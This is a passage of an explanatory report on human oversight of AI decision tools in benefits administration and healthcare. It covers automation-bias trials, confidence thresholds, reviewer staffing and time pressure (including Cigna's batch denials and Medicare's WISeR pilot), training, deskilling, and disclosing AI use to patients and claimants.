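A nudge changes how a choice is presented without restricting it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi's group tested one in a trial of 72 doctors with AI training, who were offered recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six optional recommendations contained serious errors planted for the trial. Half of the doctors also got a two-part nudge. The first part showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and the second gave each recommendation a rating and a traffic light.

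According to the trial's registered plan, three language models each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average sets the colour of a light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green at 100%. Doctors who got the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

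That is a useful gain for something so easy to add, but it may be smaller in practice. Other models may detect planted errors more easily than errors they would make themselves, and one of the three raters was from the same GPT-5.1 generation as the tool that wrote the advice. Averaging can also hide a warning. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, ratings of 100, 100 and 70 would average 90 and produce an orange light despite the one low rating. Showing the lowest rating alongside the average would fix that.

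A good signal could also help reviewers accept correct advice. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) asked 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits difficult questions about food benefits. On the hardest questions, the caseworkers got 22% right without suggestions and only 65% right with suggestions that were always correct.

### Why the results differ

The arrangements that worked best mostly gave reviewers new information. The traffic light showed doctors which recommendations to doubt, and the court assistant directed students to the right page. Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice adds no information, so its value depends on how good the reviewer's own evidence is. Yan's trainees worked from written scenarios with details that contradicted the bad advice. Participants in the heart-sound trial had only a sound they were unsure about and a tool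 with an impressive record.

The tool's accuracy matters too. The doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues worked with an AI that outscored them, so they had more to gain than to lose from its answers. Being as open to advice from a tool that is often wrong would do harm. Trials that report only an average score can hide this problem, because the average can rise even if reviewers get no better at rejecting bad advice.

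Judging first therefore looks most promising when the file contains evidence that can settle the question and the reviewer knows how to interpret it. Benefit claims often meet both conditions. For an ambiguous scan or sound, a second independent reading would probably help more.

### Handing over uncertain cases

A deployer can also use the tool's uncertainty to decide which cases go to a person. Many tools give each answer a confidence score, which estimates the probability that the answer is right. The deployer first has to check these scores on old cases with known answers. About 90% of the answers with a score of 90% should be correct. The deployer then sets a threshold and sends every case that scores below it to a person.

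Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 claims and gets 90 wrong.

| Confidence score | Claims | Wrong answers | Claims checked per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 80% | 150 | 48 | 3 |
| 80% to 95% | 250 | 30 | 8 |
| Above 95% | 600 | 12 | 50 |

With the threshold at 80%, officers get 15% of the claims, which contain just over half of the errors. Raising it to 95% gives them 40% of the claims, which contain 78 of the 90 errors, though officers won't catch all 78.

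The other 12 are mistakes made with high confidence, and no threshold short of checking everything would reliably find them, because the tool calculates its confidence from the same data and learned patterns as its answer. If an interview note leaves out the two days that a claimant spent in bed, the tool can give a high confidence score to the conclusion that she walks well. Checking the answer with three other models wouldn't help if they used the same note. A fault or an unfamiliar kind of case can also produce a wrong answer with a high score. Fox Rothschild's *12 myths about automated decision making systems per the EDPS* (2025) summarises a similar point from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data. According to that summary, most systems can't accurately assess their own limits, so they may fail to hand over control when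 they should.

The deployer therefore needs rules for review that don't depend on the score. For example, it could send a human reviewer every proposed refusal, every file with a missing document, and every case in which the claimant disputes the record. Random checks of high-scoring cases can show how many mistakes remain among them.

The threshold doesn't remove legal duties either. If nobody reviews the 600 high-scoring claims, the decisions on them are solely automated. For a disability benefit, an officer will usually have to look at every claim, and the agency can use the score to decide how closely.

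### When to withhold advice

A tool can refer an uncertain case to an officer without suggesting an answer. In the experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, incorrect suggestions cut caseworkers' accuracy by two thirds on the questions that unaided caseworkers found easiest. The officer is probably better off with the documents and the reason for the uncertainty, such as two conflicting dates, and no suggested answer.

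Alternatively, the tool can comment only after the officer has decided. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the US food benefit programme. A caseworker makes a preliminary decision, a language model checks it against the file and the state's written rules, and a reviewer looks at any discrepancy before payment. The caseworker's first judgement stays independent, and the tool interrupts only when it finds something. But the reviewer may dismiss a correct flag, and staff may come to treat unflagged cases as approved. The simulation assumes that AI can detect only some kinds of error, such as data entry mistakes.

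A tool can also help officials investigate a case while leaving the decision to them. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a tool that suggests follow-up questions for the worker and the employer in Colorado unemployment claims. Officials rated it highly, and the questions they wrote with it were much better than those in past cases. But in a randomised trial, officials without the tool did just as well and took no longer. They too had apparently improved on past practice, perhaps because they were taking part in a test. An agency that compared the tool only with past cases might therefore have bought it for a benefit that the trial didn't find.

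### When a second person should check

In double reading for breast screening, an arbitration step settles disagreements between the two radiologists. Programmes differ in how they arbitrate and what information readers share, according to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*.

If each of two reviewers independently catches 60% of errors, together they miss only

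0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or 16%

This calculation fails if the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and defers to it. It also fails if both reviewers rely on the same misleading summary, because they will tend to miss the same errors. The second reviewer should start from the original documents.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends independent oversight by more than one person for decisions that have legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. Taken literally, this recommendation would cover every benefit award and roughly double the work. Limiting the second check to refusals and stopped payments would reserve the extra time for decisions where a mistake does the most harm.

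The checklist also calls for a formal way to resolve disagreements, including when a reviewer disagrees with a tool's high-confidence result. If reviewers have to involve a manager only when they disagree with the tool, they may agree because it's the easier way to finish the case. It's better to base the second check on the outcome, so that a refusal gets one whether or not the reviewer agreed with the tool.

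### A review screen for a disability claim

Suppose the woman who can walk to the shop only on good days claims a disability benefit, and one rule depends on whether she can walk 200 metres on most days. The screen below is laid out like the court assistant, but the reviewer makes a first judgement before seeing any advice. None of these trials tested this full combination, so an agency should try it on old cases first.

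1. **Read the evidence.** The screen shows the rule and the passages about walking that the tool has found in the interview transcript and medical letters. Each passage links to its page, and a list shows which documents are missing. The screen hides sensitive details that the officer doesn't need, as the EDPS advises. There is no recommendation yet. The officer reads, "I can walk to the shop on a good day, but then I'm in bed for two days."
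2. **Record a first finding.** She chooses "can", "cannot" or "unclear" and selects the passage she relied on. If she chooses "unclear", the screen helps her draft a question to the claimant. Here she chooses "cannot", because one good day followed by two in bed is at most one day in three.
3. **See the tool's finding.** The tool stored its answer before she began. The screen now shows that answer with the quote behind it and the strongest passage against it. If the confidence score is below the threshold, she sees only the reason for the uncertainty. In this case the tool has answered "can" and quoted the first half of the sentence, and the second half appears as the passage against.
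4. **Make the final finding.** She can keep her answer or change it. Both take the same number of clicks and require a reason, and she can award the benefit without asking a manager.
5. **Get a second view before refusing.** If the claim is heading for refusal, another officer completes the first two steps without seeing either earlier finding. A named senior officer settles any disagreement.

The system can automatically record most of this, including which pages the officer opened and when, both of her findings, and the tool's version, answer and confidence score. But the officer has to write the reason herself. "Agree with recommendation" isn't enough, since someone who had read nothing could write it. For this claim, two sentences would be enough: "She walks to the shop on good days, then spends two days in bed. That is not most days, and the tool's quote leaves out the second half."

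## Staffing and training the reviewers

An officer who reviews disability claims needs enough time as well as a well-designed screen. If her agency's tool makes 3,000 recommendations a day and each takes 4 minutes to check properly, checking them all takes 200 hours. Meetings, messages and breaks leave most people about 6 hours a day for reviewing, so the agency needs 34 reviewers working each day. If 15% of staff are on leave, ill or in training on a typical day, it has to employ 40.

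If it has only 5 reviewers, each gets 600 cases a day and has 36 seconds per case. That is long enough to read a name, a recommendation and perhaps one figure, but not a medical letter.

### How review turns into signing

If the five reviewers insist on 4 minutes per case, they can check 450 cases a day, and the other 2,550 join a backlog. Managers notice a backlog immediately, but wrongly refused claims come to light months later or not at all. Reviewers therefore face pressure to go faster.

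Checking can lapse without anyone deciding to stop. Suppose one reviewer sees something odd in 30 of her 600 cases and gives each of them the full 4 minutes. That takes two hours and leaves 25 seconds for each of the others. If she does the same for 60 cases, the other 540 get 13 seconds each. Any extra time she spends on one claimant leaves less for the rest, and agreeing with the tool is usually the quickest way to catch up.

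Understaffing often starts in the business case. If officers took 12 minutes to decide a case without the tool, the agency needed 100 of them. With the tool and proper checking, it needs 34. Cutting the number to 5 would save more, but only by giving up the review. Bruno Bossola, whose company Meterian sells security software, argues that a business case that counts the time AI saves must also count the time needed to verify its output. He also warns public bodies against removing experienced staff before they know how much checking there is to do.

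### Review times at insurers

The best-documented review times come from US health insurers. They employ doctors, called medical directors, to make the coverage denials that in many states only a doctor may make.

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica described the PxDx system at Cigna, one of the largest insurers. PxDx checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was on Cigna's list of accepted reasons for the test or treatment. It used rules rather than a learned model, so like Robodebt it isn't strictly an AI tool. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went to a medical director, who could reject claims in batches. According to company records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

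At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At 4 minutes each, they would take 20,000 hours, or 83 doctors working full time for two months. Cigna sent its monthly performance spreadsheet to just over 70 doctors. A claim for a routine blood test may need less than 4 minutes, but even one minute per claim would have occupied 21 doctors full time for those two months.

Cigna disputes this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which Cigna filed jointly with patients who are suing it, the patients call the process rubber-stamping, while Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. Cigna's list doesn't include the patient's medical record. In one case, Cigna refused to pay for a vitamin D test, and an outside doctor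 who read the patient's record found the test medically necessary.

No court has decided who is right. Courthouse News reported that a judge let part of the case go ahead in 2025, citing Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) proposed a timetable in which they would argue until March 2027 over whether the case can be a class action.

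Cigna's doctors reviewed more expensive requests one at a time, but the company tracked their speed there too. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’ Cases Too Quickly*, Rucker and Armstrong (2024) examined company spreadsheets from early 2022 that gave each type of case a "handle time". Cigna says this was the average time its doctors took, but Debby Day, a medical director who left that year, says it was the maximum they were supposed to take.

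| Work | Time per case | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna, batch denials | 1.2 seconds | Company records, disputed by Cigna |
| Cigna, approval before treatment | 4 minutes | Handle time |
| Cigna, hospital discharge | 4.5 minutes | Handle time |
| Aetna, another insurer | About 8 minutes | Court testimony that one director can decide 10,000 cases a year |

The Aetna figure assumes 220 working days of 6 hours, and the testimony comes from a separate ProPublica article.

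The spreadsheets also gave each doctor a score. Rucker and Armstrong could reproduce most of the scores by multiplying the number of cases by the handle time and dividing by the hours worked. A doctor who spent 8 minutes on every case with a 4-minute handle time would score 50%. Cigna told Day to reach 70% or risk losing her job.

Day was slow partly because she found mistakes. Nurses prepared the cases and recommended an outcome, much as an AI tool might. In one file, a nurse recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck as unnecessary, when the injury was to the hip and the scan was needed. Correcting such errors lowered Day's score, and she says nobody would tell her how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions. Cigna calls her a disgruntled former employee, says it doesn't allow rubber-stamping, and denies that it tied doctors' pay to handle times. Whatever Cigna intended, a score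 that counts only cases and minutes makes reviewers who catch errors look like poor performers.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

In January 2026 Medicare began testing AI-supported prior authorisation, in which a doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment before giving it. The pilot, called WISeR, runs in six states and covers services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, such as spinal steroid injections for back pain. Private companies assess the requests using AI, and a qualified clinician must review every denial.

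The early problems at WISeR appeared mainly as delays. The companies are supposed to answer within 72 hours. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for the programme's records, which include a request left unanswered for 83 days. Senator Cantwell's office published figures from the University of Washington's hospitals, where approvals took 15 to 20 days, up from one day for urgent requests and three for standard ones before the pilot.

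A shortage of reviewers may not be the main reason. The government launched WISeR about six months after announcing it, and one company, Innovaccer, warned beforehand that its software was unfinished. The company planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. That defeats the programme's purpose for a while, but when capacity is missing, it's much safer for patients than automatic refusal.

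Careful review was possible despite the volume of denials. Two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Reviewing 20,000 denials in that time would take about four full-time clinicians at 4 minutes each, or about 18 at 20 minutes each, which seems more realistic for a file of scans and notes. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* say that clinicians with heavy workloads will defer to the AI. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without knowing how many clinicians there are and how long they spend on each case. In a letter covered by Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*, members of Congress complained that Medicare's administrators had released no comprehensive data on the pilot.

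Under the payment rules, the companies earn money from spending they prevent, though not from denials reversed on appeal, and poor quality scores reduce their payments by only 5 to 10%. These rules give some reason to worry about understaffing, because a company that hires more clinicians has to pay their salaries and may also earn less if those clinicians approve more requests. A deployer that buys review from a contractor should therefore pay the same for approvals and denials, and write staffing levels into the contract.

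Compared with other states, use of spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and use of the other targeted services by 19.5% in the first six months, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). The researchers can't yet tell whether the care patients went without was wasteful or necessary. In CBS News's *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, the director of the Medicare innovation centre says the aim is to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care. OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026) reports that Virtix, which handles requests in Washington state, acknowledged procedural problems but called them natural for a pilot.

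### When there are too few reviewers

An agency that can afford only five reviewers should decide which 450 cases a day they will check, instead of claiming that they check all 3,000. Proposed refusals should come first. If there are more than 450 of those a day, the agency needs more staff or has to use the tool for fewer cases. Where the law requires a person to be involved in every decision, the agency can't leave the unchecked cases to the tool alone.

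Organisations also need to plan cover for absent reviewers. Bossola suggests a rehearsal in which a stand-in gets an AI summary with a plausible omission and has to check it against the records available on that shift. The organisation can then see whether the stand-in finds the original document and has permission to stop the decision, and how long the check takes. If the check takes more time than the staff have, Bossola would narrow the tool's role until the team can supervise it.

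### How well prepared reviewers are

Clinicians have started using AI much faster than employers have trained them. Thompson reports that in the West Health-Gallup survey of 1,007 US clinicians, 89% had used AI for work in the past year but only 20% had any formal training in it.

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 73% of doctors reported some training, but this counted any amount from any source. Only 11% of those with training said they had received a lot, or about 8% of all the doctors who answered. Nine in ten wanted more. They preferred training built into their work or their record system, and only 14% wanted it from AI companies, which know their tools best but have little incentive to dwell on how those tools fail.

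Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* reports that 70% of nurses use AI for work at least weekly, up from 46% in 2025. The exact figures deserve some caution because Wolters Kluwer sells clinical AI tools and the whole survey covered 355 clinicians.

The closest figures for public services cover organisations' barriers to using AI, not how many staff have learned to check a tool's output. In the Local Government Association's *State of the Sector* (2025), English councils named lack of funding (62%), staff capability (56%) and staff capacity (52%) as the biggest barriers. Only a third of councils replied, and the survey went to heads of IT and other senior staff, who may have been thinking of technical skills more than of a housing officer's ability to spot a bad summary. Central government reported a similar shortage in a 2023 National Audit Office survey, where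 70% of 87 public bodies called skills a barrier to adopting AI.

Employers and unions describe the problem differently. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, calls for a strategic effort to give the workforce the skills to benefit from AI. The County Councils Network's *County Spotlight shines a light on how councils are embracing technology* attributes slow progress to staff capacity, funding and training. The union National Nurses United is more concerned with who has the final say, and argues that AI must not replace nurses' judgement. In its 2024 survey of more than 2,300 US nurses, 60% didn't trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. A union's survey probably attracts critical members, but the union's concern matters in practice to deployers, because training nurses to spot an AI tool's errors helps little if they can't change its score.

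### What training should contain

A list of the ways a particular tool goes wrong is more useful to reviewers than general lessons on how AI works. Nina Kottler, a radiologist and chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that radiologists should know not just that a tool is 95% accurate but also, for example, that it will be wrong on 30% of scans if the patient moved in the scanner. A benefits officer might need to know that the tool confuses weekly with monthly pay, or quotes only the first half of a sentence.

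Reviewers should also practise on wrong outputs, because they may see few in ordinary work and miss some of those. An agency can take 20 old cases with known answers, including six or seven where the tool made a real mistake, and have each reviewer decide them and then discuss what they missed. The set should also include correct outputs that look suspicious, or reviewers may learn to overrule everything.

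Reviewers also need to practise overriding the tool on the actual screen. They need to know whom to call when they suspect a wider fault, what happens to the claimant's money in the meantime, and that a delay for a good reason won't count against them. A new version of the tool may fail in new ways, so the training has to be repeated after major updates.

Some reviewers will need individual follow-up. Kottler would talk to a radiologist who accepts 99 of every 100 answers from a tool known to be 95% accurate, since at least four of the accepted answers must have been wrong. This comparison is reliable only over several hundred cases, because the tool may have done unusually well on a single batch. An acceptance rate of 95% doesn't prove good judgement either, as the radiologist could have rejected correct answers and accepted wrong ones.

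None of this is expensive. Two days of training a year for each reviewer takes about 1% of their working time.

### Whether training works

There is little direct evidence that training makes reviewers better at catching an AI tool's errors. All the doctors in Qazi's trial had taken a course on evaluating AI output, but planted errors still lowered their scores. The course may have prevented a larger drop, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Colorado's child protection workers, who had practised on misleading scores, used their tool well. They all had the same practice, so it is unclear how much it contributed.

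Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, isolated the effect of experiencing an aid's failures during training. They had 24 people run a simulated process control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some participants experienced wrong diagnoses during training, while others only heard that the aid could be wrong. Those who had experienced failures later checked more of the evidence before following the aid's advice, but the training didn't remove the risk of following a false recommendation.

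This was a tiny study of a different kind of work, with an aid much simpler than today's AI. It still gives some support for having reviewers practise on wrong outputs rather than just warning them about such outputs. Until someone runs a similar trial with officials or clinicians, a deployer shouldn't treat a training certificate as evidence that its reviewers catch mistakes.

### Deskilling

Even well-trained reviewers may lose their skills if they rely on a tool to do the work for them. This loss, called deskilling, matters for review because a doctor who can no longer find a growth unaided is less likely to notice when the tool has missed one.

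The best-known evidence comes from Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

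| | Patients | Adenoma found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived, without AI | 795 | 28.4 |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4 |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3 |

The 6-point fall in unaided work (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. If it reflects lost skill, these doctors lost it quickly, even though each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

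Critics doubt that AI was the cause. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The bottom row fits that explanation, because colonoscopies with AI found fewer adenomas than colonoscopies did before it arrived. If only the doctors' unaided skill had changed, one would expect them to find at least as many. But the row also fits a severe loss of skill that the tool only partly made up for. A before-and-after study can't separate these explanations. That would take a trial that assigned some doctors to work with AI for several months and others to work without it, and then tested both groups unaided.

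In Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 74% of clinicians foresaw deskilling as one of the greatest risks of relying too much on AI. This figure measures worry rather than loss of skill, and people may be bad at noticing their own decline. In the American Medical Association's survey, 28% of doctors were clearly concerned about losing their own skills, but 70% were concerned about current students and trainees.

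### Trainees who never learn the skill

The doctors may be right to worry more about trainees. An experienced doctor who gets rusty can practise, but a trainee who has always worked with the tool has no earlier skill to recover. Trainees also need a different test, because a study like the Polish one compares doctors with their own earlier performance and so can't detect the problem in someone who never learned to work without AI.

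Dividing work between people and AI can make this worse. If a council lets its tool settle the simple housing applications, a new officer starts with the hard ones, without having learned from simple cases what a normal file looks like. If an agency relies for its safeguard on people who learned the work before the tool arrived, like Allegheny County's hotline workers, it will gradually lose that safeguard as they retire, even if the tool and the procedure stay the same.

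### What it costs to keep skills alive

The skills worth preserving are those a reviewer uses to catch the tool's errors and those the service would need if the tool broke down. Officers can lose other skills, such as adding up a waiting list by hand.

**Regular unaided work** is the most realistic practice, but it may harm patients or claimants. Colonoscopies with AI reveal more polyps, according to an analysis of 43 trials reported by Knowable Magazine. In the Polish centres, after the tool arrived, the adenoma detection rate was 2.9 percentage points lower without AI than with it. If doctors there did one colonoscopy in ten without AI, then in every 1,000 patients about three more would leave with all their adenomas undetected. That might be worthwhile if the practice kept doctors more skilled for the other 900, but no one has shown that it does. Aviation has a similar problem with autopilots,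 and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. A hospital could likewise choose low-risk cases for unaided work, or let the doctor finish alone and then run the tool as a second check.

**Simulation** puts no patient at risk. A benefits officer who decides ten old claims a month without the tool, at 12 minutes each, spends two hours on it, less than 2% of her reviewing time. She also learns the right answer immediately, which rarely happens in real work. Old scans and claims suit this well, but colonoscopy is harder to simulate. People may also try harder in an exercise than in their ordinary work.

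Reviewers also get daily practice if they record their own judgement before seeing the tool's, but this makes the review slower. This approach is probably the best option for officials, provided they have enough time to form a real judgement.

The simplest remedy for trainees is to delay their use of the tool. Suppose a new officer decides her first 200 claims without it, and a supervisor goes through her mistakes with her. If each claim takes her 12 minutes instead of 4, she spends about 27 extra hours, or four to five working days, and the supervisor's time is additional. That is little time compared with the years she may spend checking the tool's work.

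## Keeping patients and citizens in contact with a person

A well-trained officer with enough time can decide a claim correctly without speaking to the claimant. Research on human oversight is mostly about how well the officer, judge or doctor performs with an AI tool. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that the person affected by the decision matters too, and needs room to understand, question and change it. In practice, that depends on ordinary things, such as whether the decision letter gives a reason and whether anyone answers the phone.

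### What contact adds

Talking to the person affected can improve the decision itself. The British family that lost child benefit after missing a flight could have explained in a minute that their child had a seizure at check-in. A more accurate system would probably have made the same mistake, because the seizure wasn't in its data.

Contact with a person can also matter when it doesn't change the decision. A patient whose insurer refuses to cover an operation may want to ask why, hear the answer again in simpler words and find out what else could help. In the qualitative study *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Care*, patients accepted that AI can be effective but firmly believed it couldn't replace empathy and personal interaction. The evidence from experiments on written replies is more complicated.

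### Empathy from AI and from people

People often prefer AI replies to human ones when they don't know who wrote them. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reviews eight studies that measured empathy, and AI replies generally scored as well as doctors' replies or better. In one, clinicians compared ChatGPT's and doctors' answers to 195 questions from an online forum. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, against 4.6% of the doctors' answers. Doctors who answer strangers on a forum have little reason to write at length, so the gap is weak evidence of how they talk to their own patients.

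In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people read replies to descriptions of personal experiences. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew who had written each reply.

Labelling a reply as human or AI affects how people receive it. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 people, who received replies about their own emotional situations. AI wrote every reply, but participants who were told that a person had written theirs found the replies more empathic and supportive. The effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, so the label may matter less for practical messages, such as one about opening hours.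 Some participants would wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get a chatbot's at once, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*.

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people choose between human and AI replies and always told them the truth about the source. Across four studies, participants chose the human reply 57% to 62% of the time, yet they rated the AI replies higher and said these made them feel more heard. The AI's lead was about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when students wrote the human replies, and about 0.2 when the researchers used human replies selected for quality. Knowing that AI wrote a text apparently makes people value it less, but they can still rate a good AI text above a mediocre human one.

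These experiments measure how a short text feels to someone who reads it once. The human writers were mostly strangers, and Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that a reply from someone the recipient knows might compare differently. The ratings don't measure whether the advice was right, whether anyone followed it, or whether the writer could do anything about the problem. A chatbot could write a kind reply to a claimant whose payments have stopped but be unable to restart them. The results give decent support for letting AI help word letters, but little for removing the person who answers when the recipient calls.

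### Telling people that AI is involved

Many patients don't know whether AI plays a part in their care. In Pew's June 2026 survey of US adults, 16% said a provider had used it, 37% said none had and 46% weren't sure (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). In *Sociotechnical influences on the adoption and use of AI-enabled clinical decision support*, three ophthalmologists who had used AI in their clinics said their patients didn't know about it because it ran in the background.

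In the Pew survey, 72% called it extremely or very important that a provider tells them about AI use. The share who wanted to be told depended on the task:

| Task | Want to be told (%) |
|---|---|
| Analysing scans | 81 |
| Making a diagnosis | 81 |
| Explaining lab results | 80 |
| Taking notes in an appointment | 72 |
| Ordering repeat prescriptions | 64 |
| Scheduling an appointment | 56 |

Some patients don't see the point of being told about AI. One man in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* compared his doctor to a plumber, whose tools he wouldn't ask about. Another patient wanted to know when AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. A clinic can serve both by briefly mentioning the tool and offering to say more.

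However, clinics have a reason not to tell patients that their doctors use AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 US adults advertisements for fictitious family doctors. On a five-point scale, willingness to book an appointment was 3.61 when the advertisement didn't mention AI, 3.32 when it said the doctor used AI for administration and 3.16 when it said the doctor used AI for diagnosis. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a similar penalty among 1,030 adults, which was larger among people under 45. The comparison doctor in that study promised never to use AI, which may itself have appealed to participants.

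People who see a stranger's advertisement have almost nothing to judge the doctor by except the mention of AI. In the focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, patients generally said that AI use wouldn't change their opinion of their own doctor, whom some had known for years. People don't always predict their reactions well, but AI use probably lowers patients' opinion of a doctor less when they have an established relationship.

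The effect of disclosing AI authorship was also small for messages to patients. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory panel at Duke University's health system. Satisfaction was 0.13 points lower on a five-point scale when the message named AI rather than a human as the author. 78% were satisfied with messages labelled as written by AI, compared with 82% for those labelled as written by a human.

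Honesty is worth that small loss, and staying silent about AI's help may not prevent it for long. Rubin and colleagues found that people valued a supposedly human reply less when they suspected AI had helped with it. As more people come to expect AI, more will suspect it in messages that don't mention it.

The disclosure also needs careful wording. Of the five disclosures that Cavalier and colleagues tested, the one most often ranked first was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". It may be popular because it gives the doctor most of the credit. In the experiment, though, doctors had barely changed the replies that AI wrote. "An AI tool drafted this message, and Dr T checked it" would be more accurate, if Dr T did check it.

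Public agencies are in a weaker position than clinics because people dealing with them can't rely on a doctor they know. In the countries surveyed for the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), only 34% of people were confident that government would be open about how and where it uses AI. While 37% were confident that humans would keep the final say in critical areas, 36% were not. Tools that assess eligibility for benefits are already in use in Britain but get little public attention, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025).

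British respondents want to know how agencies reach decisions and to be able to challenge those decisions. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 61% said that more information about how AI contributed to a decision would make them more comfortable, and 65% said the same of appeal procedures. *Citizens want the benefits of AI, but they also want to know* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that also found that the public wants more insight into how governments are using AI.

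### Having a say

Telling people about a tool doesn't give them control over it. In the Pew survey, 53% of US adults said they had little or no say over whether a provider uses AI in their care, and 17% felt they had a lot. 63% wanted more say, while 21% were comfortable with what they had.

How much choice a deployer can offer depends on the tool. A patient can easily decline an ambient scribe, in which case the doctor types the note. A patient can't opt out of a triage queue unless the hospital finds another way to rank them, but they can ask a nurse to recheck the score. People also need to be able to refuse without hardship. In the welfare experiment described by the Max Planck Society, choosing a human meant a longer wait, so a claimant who can't pay this month's rent would have no real choice.

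### Where the saved time goes

Supporters of AI in public services and medicine often argue that it will free staff to spend more time with people. Some of the ophthalmologists expected efficiency gains to allow more meaningful contact with patients, while others feared they would see less of them.

Clinicians who used ambient scribes reported giving patients more attention, but regular users also fitted in an extra visit a week. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, however, found that AI-drafted replies to patients didn't consistently save clinicians time.

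Suppose AI does save 40 minutes a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients. The doctor could spend two more minutes with each patient or add two 20-minute appointments. The extra appointments also give human contact to people who would otherwise still be waiting, so a clinic with a long waiting list could reasonably choose them. In a benefits office, higher volume more often means that staff process more files without having more conversations.

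A manager therefore has to reserve the time saved before more cases fill it. If ten officers each save 40 minutes a day and the agency sets aside half of that for calls, it gains 200 minutes a day, enough for twenty ten-minute conversations with claimants.

### Reaching someone who can act

Those conversations help most if the person on the phone can act on the caller's problem. An agency can let helpline workers put a decision to stop a payment on hold for a few days, correct an obvious factual error and book a call with the officer who made the decision, without letting every worker decide claims. In a hospital, a receptionist who hears that a waiting patient's jaw pain has got worse should be able to have a nurse look at the patient again immediately.

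People who can't use websites or apps may never get that far. Research can also easily miss them, since many of the experiments on empathy and disclosure recruited participants online. For its survey on data and AI, the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation interviewed 200 digitally excluded adults as well as 4,000 members of the public, according to Government Transformation's *CDEI says public have mixed feelings about data and AI*. The survey found continuing concern about fairness to older and digitally excluded people. Global Government Forum's *License to build* reports that the British public also opposes uses of AI that could create a "two-tier" society.

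The OECD advises governments to keep several channels open. A phone number that only plays a recorded message about the website doesn't count as one, and Robodebt's letters didn't even include the compliance division's number. People who call, visit or write should reach staff with the same powers, and get the same deadlines, as people who use the website. If software answers the phone, callers need a way to reach a person without first making the software understand them. Agencies and hospitals should also let a relative or adviser speak for the person. They should check whether anyone has opened an important message before treating a lack of reply as an answer, because a patient without a smartphone may not know that the hospital sent a test result to an app.

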